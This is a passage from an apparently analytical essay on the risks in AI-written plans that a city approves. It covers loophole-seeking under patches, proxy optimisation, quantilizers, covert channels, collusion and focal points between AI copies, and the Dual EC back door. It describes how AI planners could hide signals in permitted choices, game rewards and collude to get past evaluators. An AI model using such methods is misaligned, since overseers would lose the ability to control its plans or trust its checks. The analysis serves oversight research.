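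The theorems may be too pessimistic about real plans in one respect. Morgan's observer knows the program's text and misses nothing, whereas a planner's reader has to know the code used for the signal, look in the right place and tell the signal from an ordinary decision. Without such a reader, a planner could still encode a secret in the plan's details, but nobody would receive it.

The theorems' findings about leaks apply to plans written in plain language more easily than their remedies do. A leak needs only two permitted options that an outsider can tell apart and a chooser who knows the secret, and almost any approved plan supplies these. Determinism, ignorance-preserving refinement and Mantel's operators all need an exact description, which a plain-language plan lacks. The city can write parts of its plan precisely enough to use these remedies, awarding the contract by lot and ordering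 the districts by a published rule, but the planner will still have choices in the notices unless the city writes them itself.

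## The argument from optimisation within permitted options

A planner that is barred from its highest-ranked option can look for the next best one the rules allow. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the mathematics and AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AI system that ranks a strategy X highest. Its programmers dislike X and penalise everything they think belongs to it. The article argues that the system may then rank highest whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty.

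### Patching the goal of happiness

Arbital's example is a system whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. After its programmers improve it and give it more computing power, it begins planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from its score for any such event, the first of a series of patches.

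| What the system plans | What the programmers then penalise |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | The AI giving people any drug on the prohibited list |
| Invent a drug that is not on the list | The AI forcing any mind-altering drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
| Pay people to administer it | Anyone giving people such drugs against their will |
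| Advertise heroin so that people take it willingly | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

After the last patch, the system goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. It keeps getting more capable, until the programmers can no longer edit it if it resists. Then it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates.

The example assumes favourable conditions for the programmers, who see each bad plan before the system acts on it and can change the system's goal every time. Even so, they can't learn much from a period without bad plans. The system behaves well after a patch because it hasn't yet thought of an option that serves its goal better, and it will think of more options.

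The argument needs three premises. The first is that the patch doesn't change the system's underlying preference, so whatever made heroin attractive makes cocaine attractive too. The second is that the system searches among more alternatives than anyone can list. A ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses can be complete, because a person can check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every chemical. The third is that the patch doesn't cover everything that matters. If the system's instructions captured all human values, the programmers could just penalise "low-value outcomes". Arbital compares that phrase with "poisonous", a single word for an extremely complicated set of molecules.

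A commenter named Paul argues under the article that nobody is likely to build a system that maximises something subject to improvised penalties, because the design "looks totally doomed". On this view, the argument is a good reason to avoid such designs but doesn't count against better ones. He was told that advanced systems will probably end up searching a rich space for a maximum anyway. Paul's point offers little reassurance to someone who approves plans, because an approver usually didn't design the planner and can only add restrictions to what it proposes.

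### From prohibitions to plans

The argument doesn't automatically apply to an approved plan, because a plan lists what is required, while the programmers' patches list what is forbidden and permit everything else. Arbital's recommendation resembles an approved plan, since it would keep an AI system within strategies that people have positively approved instead of banning bad ones from an ever-growing set.

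A plan is more restrictive than a prohibition if its steps name the acceptable options and the approver treats anything else as a breach. For example, "Buy from one of these sixteen suppliers" excludes a seventeenth that nobody had thought of, even if that supplier would satisfy "don't buy from a firm that sells data". But a list of required steps doesn't exclude extra ones unless the plan says that the planner may do nothing else. Without that restriction, a planner that completes all four steps of the water-meter plan and also does a fifth thing has still completed the plan.

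Even with that clause, a plan leaves the same gap inside each step. If an approver dislikes some of the texts that the step "write the notices" permits, they have to write a prohibition describing those texts. The supplier step is more like noughts and crosses, because someone can examine all sixteen firms. Approving options in advance protects approvers only to the extent that they have examined those options.

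The approver could instead set a minimum standard for the result. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, prove how well this can work. In their main model, an agent examines *n* candidates drawn at random and proposes one, and the principal sees only that one. Each candidate has a value *x* to the principal and a value *y* to the agent. The principal announces beforehand that it will accept only candidates whose *x* reaches a threshold. With a well-chosen threshold, the principal can expect at least half of what it would have got by examining all *n* candidates itself, however different the agent's interests are. If *x* and *y* are independent and ties are impossible, this guarantee rises to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%.

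The principal must know how many candidates the agent examined and be able to measure *x*, the proposal's whole value to the principal, but it doesn't need to know what the agent wants. A city, for example, can measure a supplier's price and delivery dates but can't set a threshold for something it forgot to consider.

### When the measure leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how an agent affects the things its measure omits. In the paper's model, the world has *L* attributes, and the human's utility *U* increases with each of them. The agent maximises a proxy, a substitute measure that increases with only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*. A state *s* is possible only if it meets the constraint C(*s*) ≤ 0. C also increases with every attribute, so once C(*s*) reaches 0, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.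 Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The agent changes the world gradually, raising the proxy as high as it can go, or forever if the proxy has no upper limit.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could score higher by lowering it a little and spending the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

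Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum needn't be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. For any level of utility *u*, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the human's utility down to *u* or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds exactly when, for every *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition, because each further gain in a measured attribute becomes worth less than what the agent gives up for it.

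Their example is a service that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the service starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, which gives a utility of 16. As the agent shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. Utility then falls until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero. It ends at 14.1, lower than at the start, although the agent's score on the proxy has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

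An approver who saw only the first half of this process would conclude that the agent was doing well. A related theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under general conditions, the true value either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once as a system optimises a proxy harder.

The agent in the model causes harm because it is indifferent to what its measure omits, not because it is hostile. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an omission does harm only when an optimiser can exploit it. The optimiser need not understand the omission, since keeping the outputs that score well can be enough to exploit it.

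For an approved plan, the planner's private goal takes the place of the proxy, and each step sets a minimum for the attributes it mentions. The planner in the water-meter plan can't leave a district without meters, but it can give up cheap servicing or public goodwill if that helps its own goal. The theorem applies less well where nothing is scarce. For example, a planner may use the order of the districts as a signal without reducing any other attribute, so competition for resources wouldn't explain the harm. The theorem also assumes that the agent can keep optimising indefinitely, but a planner choosing among four suppliers soon runs out of options.

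Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to make the agent hold constant every attribute omitted from its proxy. Any gain in a suitably defined proxy is then a real gain, but someone has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for the human to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This achieves nothing against the worst possible agent, which might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny increase in its score, so the human's safest move is to switch it off immediately. Regular replacement is certain to help only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. A city that relies on monthly progress reports assumes both of these things about its planner.

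### What a shorter list costs the planner

Simple probability gives an idea of how much a planner can gain from a limited list. Suppose that each of *n* permitted options has a private value to the planner, and that these values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best option is worth at most *x* only if all *n* are, which has probability *x*ⁿ. The average value of the best option is therefore

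∫₀¹ (1 − *x*ⁿ) d*x* = 1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Permitted options | Average value of the best | Advantage over a random pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 40,320 | 0.99998 | 0.50 |

Cutting the number of suppliers from sixteen to four lowers the planner's expected gain only from 0.94 to 0.80. A random pick would give it 0.5, so the planner keeps about two thirds of its advantage over a random pick.

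This assumes that the city cuts the list without knowing what the planner wants. If the city can instead identify and ban the planner's favourite, as the programmers did with heroin, the planner is left with the second-best of sixteen options, which has an average value of 15/17, or 0.88. Each such ban lowers the planner's average result by only 0.06, and the city needs eight bans in total to push it below the value of a random pick. But twelve such bans leave the planner with 4/17, or 0.24, compared with 0.80 after twelve random ones. Knowing the planner's goal helps the city much more than shortening the list does. The programmers in Arbital's example had that knowledge and still failed, because the list of options grew after every ban.

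These numbers depend on how the options' private values are spread. If they all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the best of sixteen is worth 0.544, hardly more than a random pick, and the city has little to fear from the planner's choice. If one option is worth 1 to the planner and the other fifteen are worth nothing, the planner gets 1 from the full list. Cutting the list to four at random keeps the valuable option only a quarter of the time, so the planner's expected gain falls to 0.25. Shortening the list therefore works well against a planner that needs one unusual option, but does little to stop one that can use almost any.

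How much the city loses depends on how far the planner's aims overlap with its own. Suppose the suppliers' values to the city are also uniform between 0 and 1. If the planner values exactly what the city values, its choice from sixteen suppliers gives the city 0.94 on average, and cutting the list to four lowers that by 0.14. If the two sets of values are unrelated, the city gets 0.5 on average, as it would from a lottery, however long the list is. If they are exactly opposed, the city averages 1/17, or 0.06, from the full list and 0.20 from the short one. An approver who doesn't know whether the planner shares the city's aims or opposes them therefore has to weigh the possible loss from shortening the list against the possible gain.

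Under the same assumptions, a quality threshold like Kleinberg and Kleinberg's can protect nearly all the value the city measures and still leave the planner about half of its advantage over a random pick. If the city's and the planner's values are unrelated and the city refuses any supplier worth less than 0.8 to it, at least one of the sixteen suppliers qualifies 97% of the time. The city's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.87, close to the 0.94 it could get by searching for itself. The planner still picks its favourite among the suppliers that qualify, and its expected payoff is 0.71.

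Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested repeated patching of loopholes. They built 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with known loopholes restored. A language model wrote strategies, a second model simulated the results, and training rewarded the strategies that scored well. A strategy that violated an existing patch earned no reward, and the researchers added a new patch for every loophole that succeeded. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, yet it rediscovered 61% of those that the real institutions later closed. The same model found 43% when it saw a growing list of patches but received no training, so training accounted for much of the effect.

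Liu and colleagues then extended five of the runs from 10 rounds to 100. The highest scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes. Many later ones scored low and used the same mechanism as before, reworded to comply with the patch. This roughly fits the arithmetic of successive bans, in which each ban reduces the gain without ending the search. Multiplying the penalties by up to twenty delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) similarly found that after some ways of cheating were blocked, models moved to others that still earned a reward.

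Liu and colleagues' experiment used simulated institutions, and a language model judged whether a strategy matched a historical loophole, though it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 cases. The training also rewarded any loophole that raised the score. The results therefore support the premise about searching among permitted options, but they don't show that a planner would start with a private goal.

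### Learning what the patches have in common

Stuart Armstrong replies to this argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that the system should learn from its patches. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its owner adds a patch that forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue vase, and later a red one. The owner could add a new patch each time, but it would be better for the robot to infer what the patches have in common and stop breaking vases.

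Armstrong's harder test starts from patches such as "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey a drunk person's orders". He asks whether a system could infer from these that it shouldn't imprison small children, and whether it could do so without simply learning to manipulate people. He left both questions open and later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

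Other commenters on the post discuss how well such learning would work. One argues that neural networks tend to find simple rules first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Someone replied that the unwanted rule is sometimes the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits the evidence as well as "do what they want" and may be easier to learn. Another commenter cites Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that played a naval wargame. When a rule change blocked a strategy, the program several times found a similar one.

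Later work has made learning from corrections more exact. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a system that optimises the repaired reward scores at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy, the behaviour used for comparison.

These methods suit a system that has misunderstood what people want and will adopt the correction. A misaligned planner may understand the general rule and still treat it as one more limit to work around. The argument assumes that the planner's preferences stay the same, so learning from patches helps only if it changes those preferences. An approver could also train a separate checker to generalise from past objections. The checker would then catch a green vase that nobody had listed, but the planner would still be looking for something that the checker misses.

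### Drawing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits the search itself. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each action's probability under some ordinary way of choosing, such as a person's. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the best fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. With *q* = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it comes close to always taking the best action.

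The guarantee holds because restricting the draw to a fraction *q* of the distribution makes any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. Expected harm of any kind is therefore at most 1/*q* times what the base distribution would cause. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of *q* = 0.1, for which the factor is 10.

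Suppose the city treats its sixteen suppliers as equally likely choices and draws by lot from the best four, so *q* = 1/4. If one of the sixteen would cause £1.6 million of hidden damage, a draw from all sixteen has an expected cost of £100,000. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most £400,000, while a planner that always picks the top-ranked supplier may cost the city the full £1.6 million. The average value of the top four, on the measure used to rank them, is 14.5/17, or 0.85, so the quantilizer gives up only 0.09 compared with always choosing the best.

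The bound on harm doesn't depend on who ranks the suppliers. Even if the planner ranks them by its private goal, no supplier becomes more than four times as likely as it was under the base distribution. But the planner still scores 0.85 on that goal, so the draw limits rare disasters much better than it limits steering. As with any lottery, the city has to hold the draw itself, and here it must also fix the base distribution.

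The guarantee weakens when a plan contains many separate draws. With *q* = 1/2 for each of eight choices, a particular combination can become 2⁸ = 256 times as likely as under the base distribution. A harm that depends on the combination, such as a message spread over several decisions, can therefore also become 256 times as likely. Drawing once from the better half of all complete plans would limit the increase to a factor of 2, but it would require ranking complete plans. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

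*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) adds that the guarantee is useful only if there is an upper limit on the part of an action's true value that the designer did not write down. Without that limit, the base distribution can look safe on average because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and a quantilizer may keep the harms while losing the benefits.

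Carey also tried quantilizers in three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop and playing video pinball. In all three, they beat systems that maximised the stated goal. A quantilizer was clearly better than plain imitation of human players only at hopping. It was somewhat worse at the other two tasks, even though pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee.

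*Quantilization*, a reference page on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem. A city that makes the random draw itself avoids the training problem, but only for steps where it can list the options and has reason to trust the base distribution.

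## Theories of signalling and coordination between separate AI instances

A message hidden in an approved plan needs both a sender and a reader, and computer security researchers have studied such pairs for more than fifty years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a running program from passing information to outsiders. In his setting, a customer gives confidential data to a service, a program owned by someone else. The service does its work and produces a bill, and the owner receives a copy. A dishonest service can make the amount billed depend on the customer's data, which lets the owner recover part of the data from the bill. Customers usually notice bad work, but Lampson points out that a leak generally leaves no sign.

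Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel because the service is supposed to produce it. He reserved the term *covert channel* for things not meant to carry information, such as the load a program puts on the computer. The free choices in an approved plan resemble the bill. The city has to announce who won the meter contract and tell residents when the crews are coming, so it can't close these channels. The city could make the choices itself, just as the customer could calculate the bill and let the owner accept or reject it. Where that is impractical, Lampson advised narrowing the channel as far as the service's usefulness allows.

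The owner in Lampson's example can set a code in advance because they control the service's program, but nobody sets one for two instances of an AI model. To work together through permitted choices alone, the planner in the meter plan and the instance that runs the inspection rota need a shared aim, a way to recognise each other, the same interpretation of the signal, and a reason to trust the reply.

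### A shared aim and a way to recognise it

Copies of one model run on the same trained parameters, so a goal that training gave to one copy is probably present in the others. But two copies' goals can be described in the same words and still be aimed at different outcomes. If both aim to have the city hand more work to their AI system, they share a goal, but if each aims for a high score on its own task, that goal gives neither a reason to help the other.

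Training may also teach agents to work for the group. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026), an online post, argues that developers do this when they train agents together on coding tasks too large for any one of them. The post calls it odd to expect AI systems to cooperate with people but not with each other, and defines collusion as cooperation that people don't want. One commenter instead defines it as a secret agreement. The commenter's definition is a poor fit for permitted choices, because the planner publishes its schedule. It is also a poor fit for the OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, since they rarely seemed to be hiding from people.

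According to the post, a definition of collusion that ignores what people want could also wrongly cover a monitor and a human auditor who together shut down an AI that is hacking a data centre. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott et al., 2023) nevertheless gives a general formal definition for learning agents that each see only part of a game. It also reports that three ways of changing the game reduce collusion, in theory and in experiments.

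Even with a common aim, the rota instance has to tell an invitation from an ordinary decision. Suppose it would read the award of the contract to one particular supplier as an invitation to cooperate. An honest planner with no preference among the sixteen suppliers would pick that one 1/16 of the time. If the rota instance believed beforehand that one planner in ten would send the invitation, then after seeing the award it should put the probability of an invitation at

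0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/16) = 0.64.

If it believed that only one planner in a hundred would do so, the probability would fall to 0.14, and an honest award would be the more likely explanation. A single permitted choice is therefore weak evidence unless the reader already has reason to suspect that the planner is an ally. Copies of one model may have such a reason, because an instance that knows the planner is its copy, and finds that it would send the invitation in the planner's place, can infer that the planner probably would too.

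### Focal points

The two instances must also read the signal the same way. There are 16! (about 21 trillion) ways to match sixteen suppliers to sixteen messages, and the sender and reader must settle on the same one without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1960 that people solve such problems by choosing a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone involved.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Players who chose at random would win one game in a hundred, but people often do better because they converge on numbers such as 1, 50 or 100.

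In the formal version, each player has a *salience function* S, which scores how much each outcome on which the players might coordinate stands out. A focal point is an outcome *e* with the highest S(*e*). If both players have the same function and the same random adjustment breaks any ties, exactly one focal point exists with probability 1. If their functions differ, they may have no focal point in common, because a different outcome may stand out most to each player.

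Copies of one model come closer to this ideal than strangers do, because the same parameters determine what stands out to each. But they don't fully meet its conditions. Instances with different instructions and tasks may notice different things. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, and each running copy draws separately, while the proof requires one random draw that both players share.

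Aharon and colleagues also tested more than 20 models on coordination questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They used a *coordination index*, the probability that two players picked at random give the same answer. If six of ten players choose 1 and four choose 50, the index is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) = 0.47. When the task was to coordinate, the models they analysed most closely were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on subtle cultural context. Groups of models from one family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups because their answers varied less.

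More reasoning didn't improve coordination. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often produced an elaborate argument and then picked the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Two copies with that habit agree only if the same option comes first in both their lists. The tests measured how well models coordinate when a task calls for it, not whether an instance would look for a focal point without being asked.

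### When one bit is enough

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting a channel to a few bits does not ensure that it can do only a little damage if the sender and the reader are *strategic*, meaning that they can reason about what to send and that they share enough knowledge of the world to have focal points.

He supposes that Lampson's customer can check only whether the bill looks plausible. She still has an *information-theoretic* guarantee, which limits what the owner can learn to the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages. But she cares about a *harm-theoretic* guarantee, which limits how badly she can be hurt.

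Suppose her file contains 1,000 yes-or-no facts, the bill can carry one bit, and only one fact, a diagnosis, would hurt her if the owner knew it. A faulty program that leaks a fact at random will leak the diagnosis one time in a thousand, while a strategic program will leak it every time. The capacity is one bit in both cases, but the expected harm from the strategic program is a thousand times greater.

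If the strategic program and the owner can both work out that the diagnosis is the fact that matters, the program doesn't have to use any of the channel to indicate which fact it is sending. This depends on the diagnosis standing out. If eight facts were equally damaging and equally prominent, the program would need three more bits (log₂ 8) to identify one.

A small signal can also select an action. Schroeder de Witt points to the game theorist Robert Aumann's 1974 work on how a mediator's recommendations can coordinate players who have several joint courses of action available. In the meter plan, the planner and the rota instance might both see two sensible ways to behave: do their jobs normally, or both favour the districts that will decide next spring's vote. One bit is enough to choose between them, because each instance can work out the details from what it already knows.

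According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three further facts holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The parties lack the shared knowledge that would make a harmful fact stand out to both of them.
- The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

The entropy condition is easy to meet when harm is spread over a long record, since the 19 bits in the meter plan reveal almost nothing about a whole household database. It is very hard to meet when a single fact matters. A diagnosis shared by one person in a hundred has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so cutting a channel from four bits to one leaves the worst case unchanged. Even a channel below 0.08 bits could improve the owner's guess, although it couldn't reliably reveal whether someone has the diagnosis.

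The note presents an argument rather than a theorem, and Schroeder de Witt describes it as a reinterpretation of confinement. Researchers who measure information leaks already weighed them by their value to an attacker. He adds that the communicating agents may themselves choose which fact is worth sending, using shared knowledge that an overseer lacks. He also argues that an overseer may be unable to predict their conventions, because a cooperative task usually has many equally good ones and training settles on one partly by chance. An outsider who can't repeat the training can't tell which convention it produced, but two copies of a model both inherit the result.

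He recommends asking which coordinated actions remain possible and limiting their worst consequences. The city would do this by applying the stricter test from the first section to the planner and the rota instance together. If every permitted combination of schedule and inspections is acceptable, a signal between the two instances can only select one of them. The signal could still reveal something confidential to an outsider.

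### Why an instance might trust the reply

An instance that understands an invitation may still report it. *On heterogeneous objectives* (Christiano, 2015) examines this risk with two agents that each get a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief one point. If the other agent interferes, the theft fails, the interfering agent earns one point, and the thief loses two. On any single day, each agent does better by stopping the other, but this doesn't guarantee that they will stop every theft when the choice repeats daily.

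That conclusion fails if the agents can make binding promises to leave each other alone. It also fails if they expect to meet again. Suppose they tolerate each other's thefts until one of them interferes, and after that neither steals again. An agent that keeps to this arrangement earns a point a day. An agent that breaks it earns two points that day, one for its own cookie and one for interfering, and nothing afterwards. If a point tomorrow is worth δ points today, keeping to the arrangement is worth

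1 + δ + δ² + ... = 1/(1 − δ),

which is at least 2 whenever δ is at least ½. So two agents that value tomorrow at least half as much as today can go on stealing indefinitely.

Agents that meet only once may still cooperate by communicating, by seeing each other's reasoning, or by knowing how the other thinks, which copies are well placed to do. If two copies both steal and tolerate, each gains a point, and if both steal and interfere, each loses one. An instance that assumes its copy will make the same choice it does will tolerate, but one that treats the copy's choice as already fixed will interfere, because interfering earns it one point more than tolerating whatever the copy does. Whether copies trust each other therefore depends partly on how they reason about decisions, which Christiano thinks designers can influence.

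He set out in detail the argument that AI systems would collude, but wasn't convinced that collusion is unavoidable. Standard training adjusts a system to do better on the inputs it received, without rewarding it for having influenced those inputs. Under simplifying assumptions, a system trained this way does nearly as well over time as any fixed alternative would have done on the same inputs. If stopping a theft scores better than allowing it, such a system learns to stop thefts, even if this leaves it worse off later.

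The assumptions don't hold for large neural networks, and Christiano allows that training might produce an agent that colludes for reasons of its own. He also limits his reassurance to systems that optimise for an immediate objective. He agrees that several agents with their own long-term goals will probably pursue some combination of those goals. A planner that wants to influence next spring's vote has a long-term goal, so the reassurance can apply to the system that checks the plan but not to the planner.

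### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Eric Drexler, who proposed the open agency model, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for systems that have goals of their own. He first made this case in a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, watch one another's actions over many rounds and all know that these conditions hold, and it is easier still if it can succeed without everyone taking part. Drexler would reverse each of these conditions by using many systems with different histories and opposed objectives, restricting what they can tell one another, and giving them separate problems instead of a continuing relationship.

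He argues that designers have practical reasons to do most of this anyway. Several competing proposals give better answers than one, and varied critics catch more mistakes. A critic rewarded for finding faults in a plan doesn't share the planner's aim. Systems with different histories have fewer focal points in common, and one-off decisions remove the future rounds that made the cookie bargain worthwhile. Adding evaluators also makes a scheme less likely to succeed if it needs all of them to stay silent. If each of twenty independent evaluators would stay silent with probability 95%, all twenty do so only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With a hundred evaluators, the figure is 0.6%.

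Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that systems much more intelligent than their designers would find a way to reach an outcome they all prefer. Their goals don't have to match. Unless the goals are exact opposites, which is hard to arrange, some bargain can leave every system better off. Christiano similarly argues that two systems set to play against each other could both gain by changing the rules of the game. For example, an evaluator that earns credit for each flaw it finds benefits if planners keep producing flawed plans.

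Drexler answered that ruling out a whole class of designs would take something like a theorem, and that nobody had produced one. He claims that some arrangements of untrusted systems prevent collusion, so an example of an arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. This is a fair reply to someone who says collusion is inevitable, but it is less help to a city, which needs to know about the particular systems that wrote and checked its meter plan.

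David Dalrymple (davidad) takes a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, his post, proposes a detailed design of this general kind. Replying to a question about collusion under the post, he says that he finds Drexler's arguments convincing, but that preventing collusion takes careful design and large groups of systems. For an unconstrained two-player game, such as a debate between two AI systems, he sides with Yudkowsky and thinks the probability of collusion "probably converges toward 1" as the systems become more intelligent. A planner checked by a single evaluator is close to that two-player case.

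He also describes a role in which AI systems would have very little means of coordinating and would achieve little by colluding. Some algorithms use an AI system's guesses only to reach an answer faster, and the answer is correct whether or not the guesses are good.

The same discussion takes up an objection from Nate Soares of MIRI, who had told Drexler that dividing the work among several systems either leaves out what makes them intelligent or leaves one of them with the whole alignment problem. Davidad accepts that his design avoids the central problem if that problem is building a system humanity could defer to forever. One reply was that the problem arises much earlier, as soon as a system has to gain new understanding to carry out an impressive task. Soares's objection reminds approvers that a capable planner with its own aim can steer results without anyone's help.

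### One model in every role

Drexler notes that the open agency model specifies roles and relationships, but not which systems fill them. A developer could therefore use copies of one model as planner, evaluator and executor, which would cause several of the conditions Drexler relies on to weaken or fail.

| What makes collusion harder | When copies of one model fill every role |
|---|---|
| Many participants | Extra copies add few independent judgements |
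| A single defector can stop it | One report is still enough, but copies tend to report together or not at all |
| Different histories and opposed aims | All copies have the same training history, and only their instructions and rewards can differ |
| Restricted communication | The designer can still impose this, but the evaluator and executor must see the plan |
| One-off decisions with little to observe | The designer can still impose this by giving each instance a single task and no memory |
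| No shared knowledge of the situation | Copies know the same things about the world and about how the others think, so the designer can withhold only details of the task |

If copies always respond alike, a group of them is no more likely than a single copy to speak up. For example, if each of twenty such copies would stay silent 95% of the time, all twenty would stay silent 95% of the time. Real instances fall somewhere between this case and full independence, because their instructions differ and each samples its outputs separately.

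Copies can also fail together without exchanging any signal. If the planner overlooks a flaw in a supplier's contract, an evaluator with the same parameters may overlook it too. This would look much like collusion to the city, even though the two instances had not coordinated.

One critic suggested to Drexler that copies might have no reason to betray each other, and that language models trained on a large part of everything ever written share a great deal of knowledge even when they aren't copies. Drexler agreed that for some purposes a designer must count several copies as a single source of information. He added that some restrictions still work, because copies can't coordinate on anything that requires new shared knowledge if they have no way to pass it on. Restricting what instances can pass on protects the city only where one instance doesn't need to see what another has chosen. The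 rota instance could work from a list of finished districts and never see the schedule, but an evaluator can't judge a plan without reading it.

Using a different model as the evaluator would restore some of the diversity Drexler wants. It wouldn't remove every focal point, because even in mixed groups, the models Aharon and colleagues tested often coordinated as well as people did.

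## A human precedent: the Dual EC random number standard

In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved Dual EC DRBG, a method by which computers produce random numbers. The method needs two points on a curve, called P and Q, and runs with almost any pair. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, supplied the two points that NIST printed in the standard. Whoever chose the points could have picked a pair that let them predict the generator's later numbers from a short sample. NIST was the approver, and another party with its own interests had chosen the details that the method left open.

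### How the points give the numbers away

Computers need unpredictable numbers for encryption keys. They also send some random numbers openly, for example when they set up a secure connection. A random number generator holds a secret number, its *state*, and at each step uses it to calculate an output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, so the outputs must not reveal it.

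An elliptic curve is a set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Multiplying a point P by a whole number *s* means adding up *s* copies of P. On the standard's curves, calculating *s*P is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from P and *s*P to *s*. Let x(A) stand for the first coordinate of a point A. If the state is *s*₁, Dual EC calculates

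output: *r*₁ = x(*s*₁Q)

next state: *s*₂ = x(*s*₁P)

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain what someone can do who sees *r*₁ and knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q:

1. Put *r*₁ into the curve's equation to recover the whole point R = *s*₁Q.
2. Multiply by *d*. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, *d*R = *d*(*s*₁Q) = *s*₁(*d*Q) = *s*₁P.
3. Take the first coordinate of the result, x(*s*₁P), which is the next state *s*₂.

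A very small curve shows this with numbers. Take *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2, and replace every result by its remainder after division by 17. Let Q = (5, 1) and *d* = 3, so P = 3Q = (10, 6). If the state is 5, the output is x(5Q) = 9 and the next state is x(5P) = 3. An attacker who sees 9 can use the equation to find that *y* must be 1 or 16. Tripling (9, 1) gives (3, 1) and tripling (9, 16) gives (3, 16), so the next state is 3 either way. The attacker can then predict the next output, x(3Q) = 10.

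Anyone could find *d* on this curve by trying all the multiples of Q. The smallest curve in the standard has about 2²⁵⁶ points, too many to search this way. But a designer who picks *d* first and uses it to calculate one point from the other knows *d* without searching.

Dual EC also drops the first 16 of the 256 bits in each output, so the attacker has to try 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities, which is a trivial amount of work. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, Shumow and Ferguson replaced Q with a point whose secret number they knew. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

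A conformance test can't detect the back door. The test starts the generator from a known state and compares its output with what the formulas give for the official P and Q. A generator with a back door passes because it follows the formulas exactly. To anyone without *d*, its output looks as random as it would if the points had no back door. As in the refinement paradox, the details satisfy the specification and still reveal a secret.

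### Warnings before and after approval

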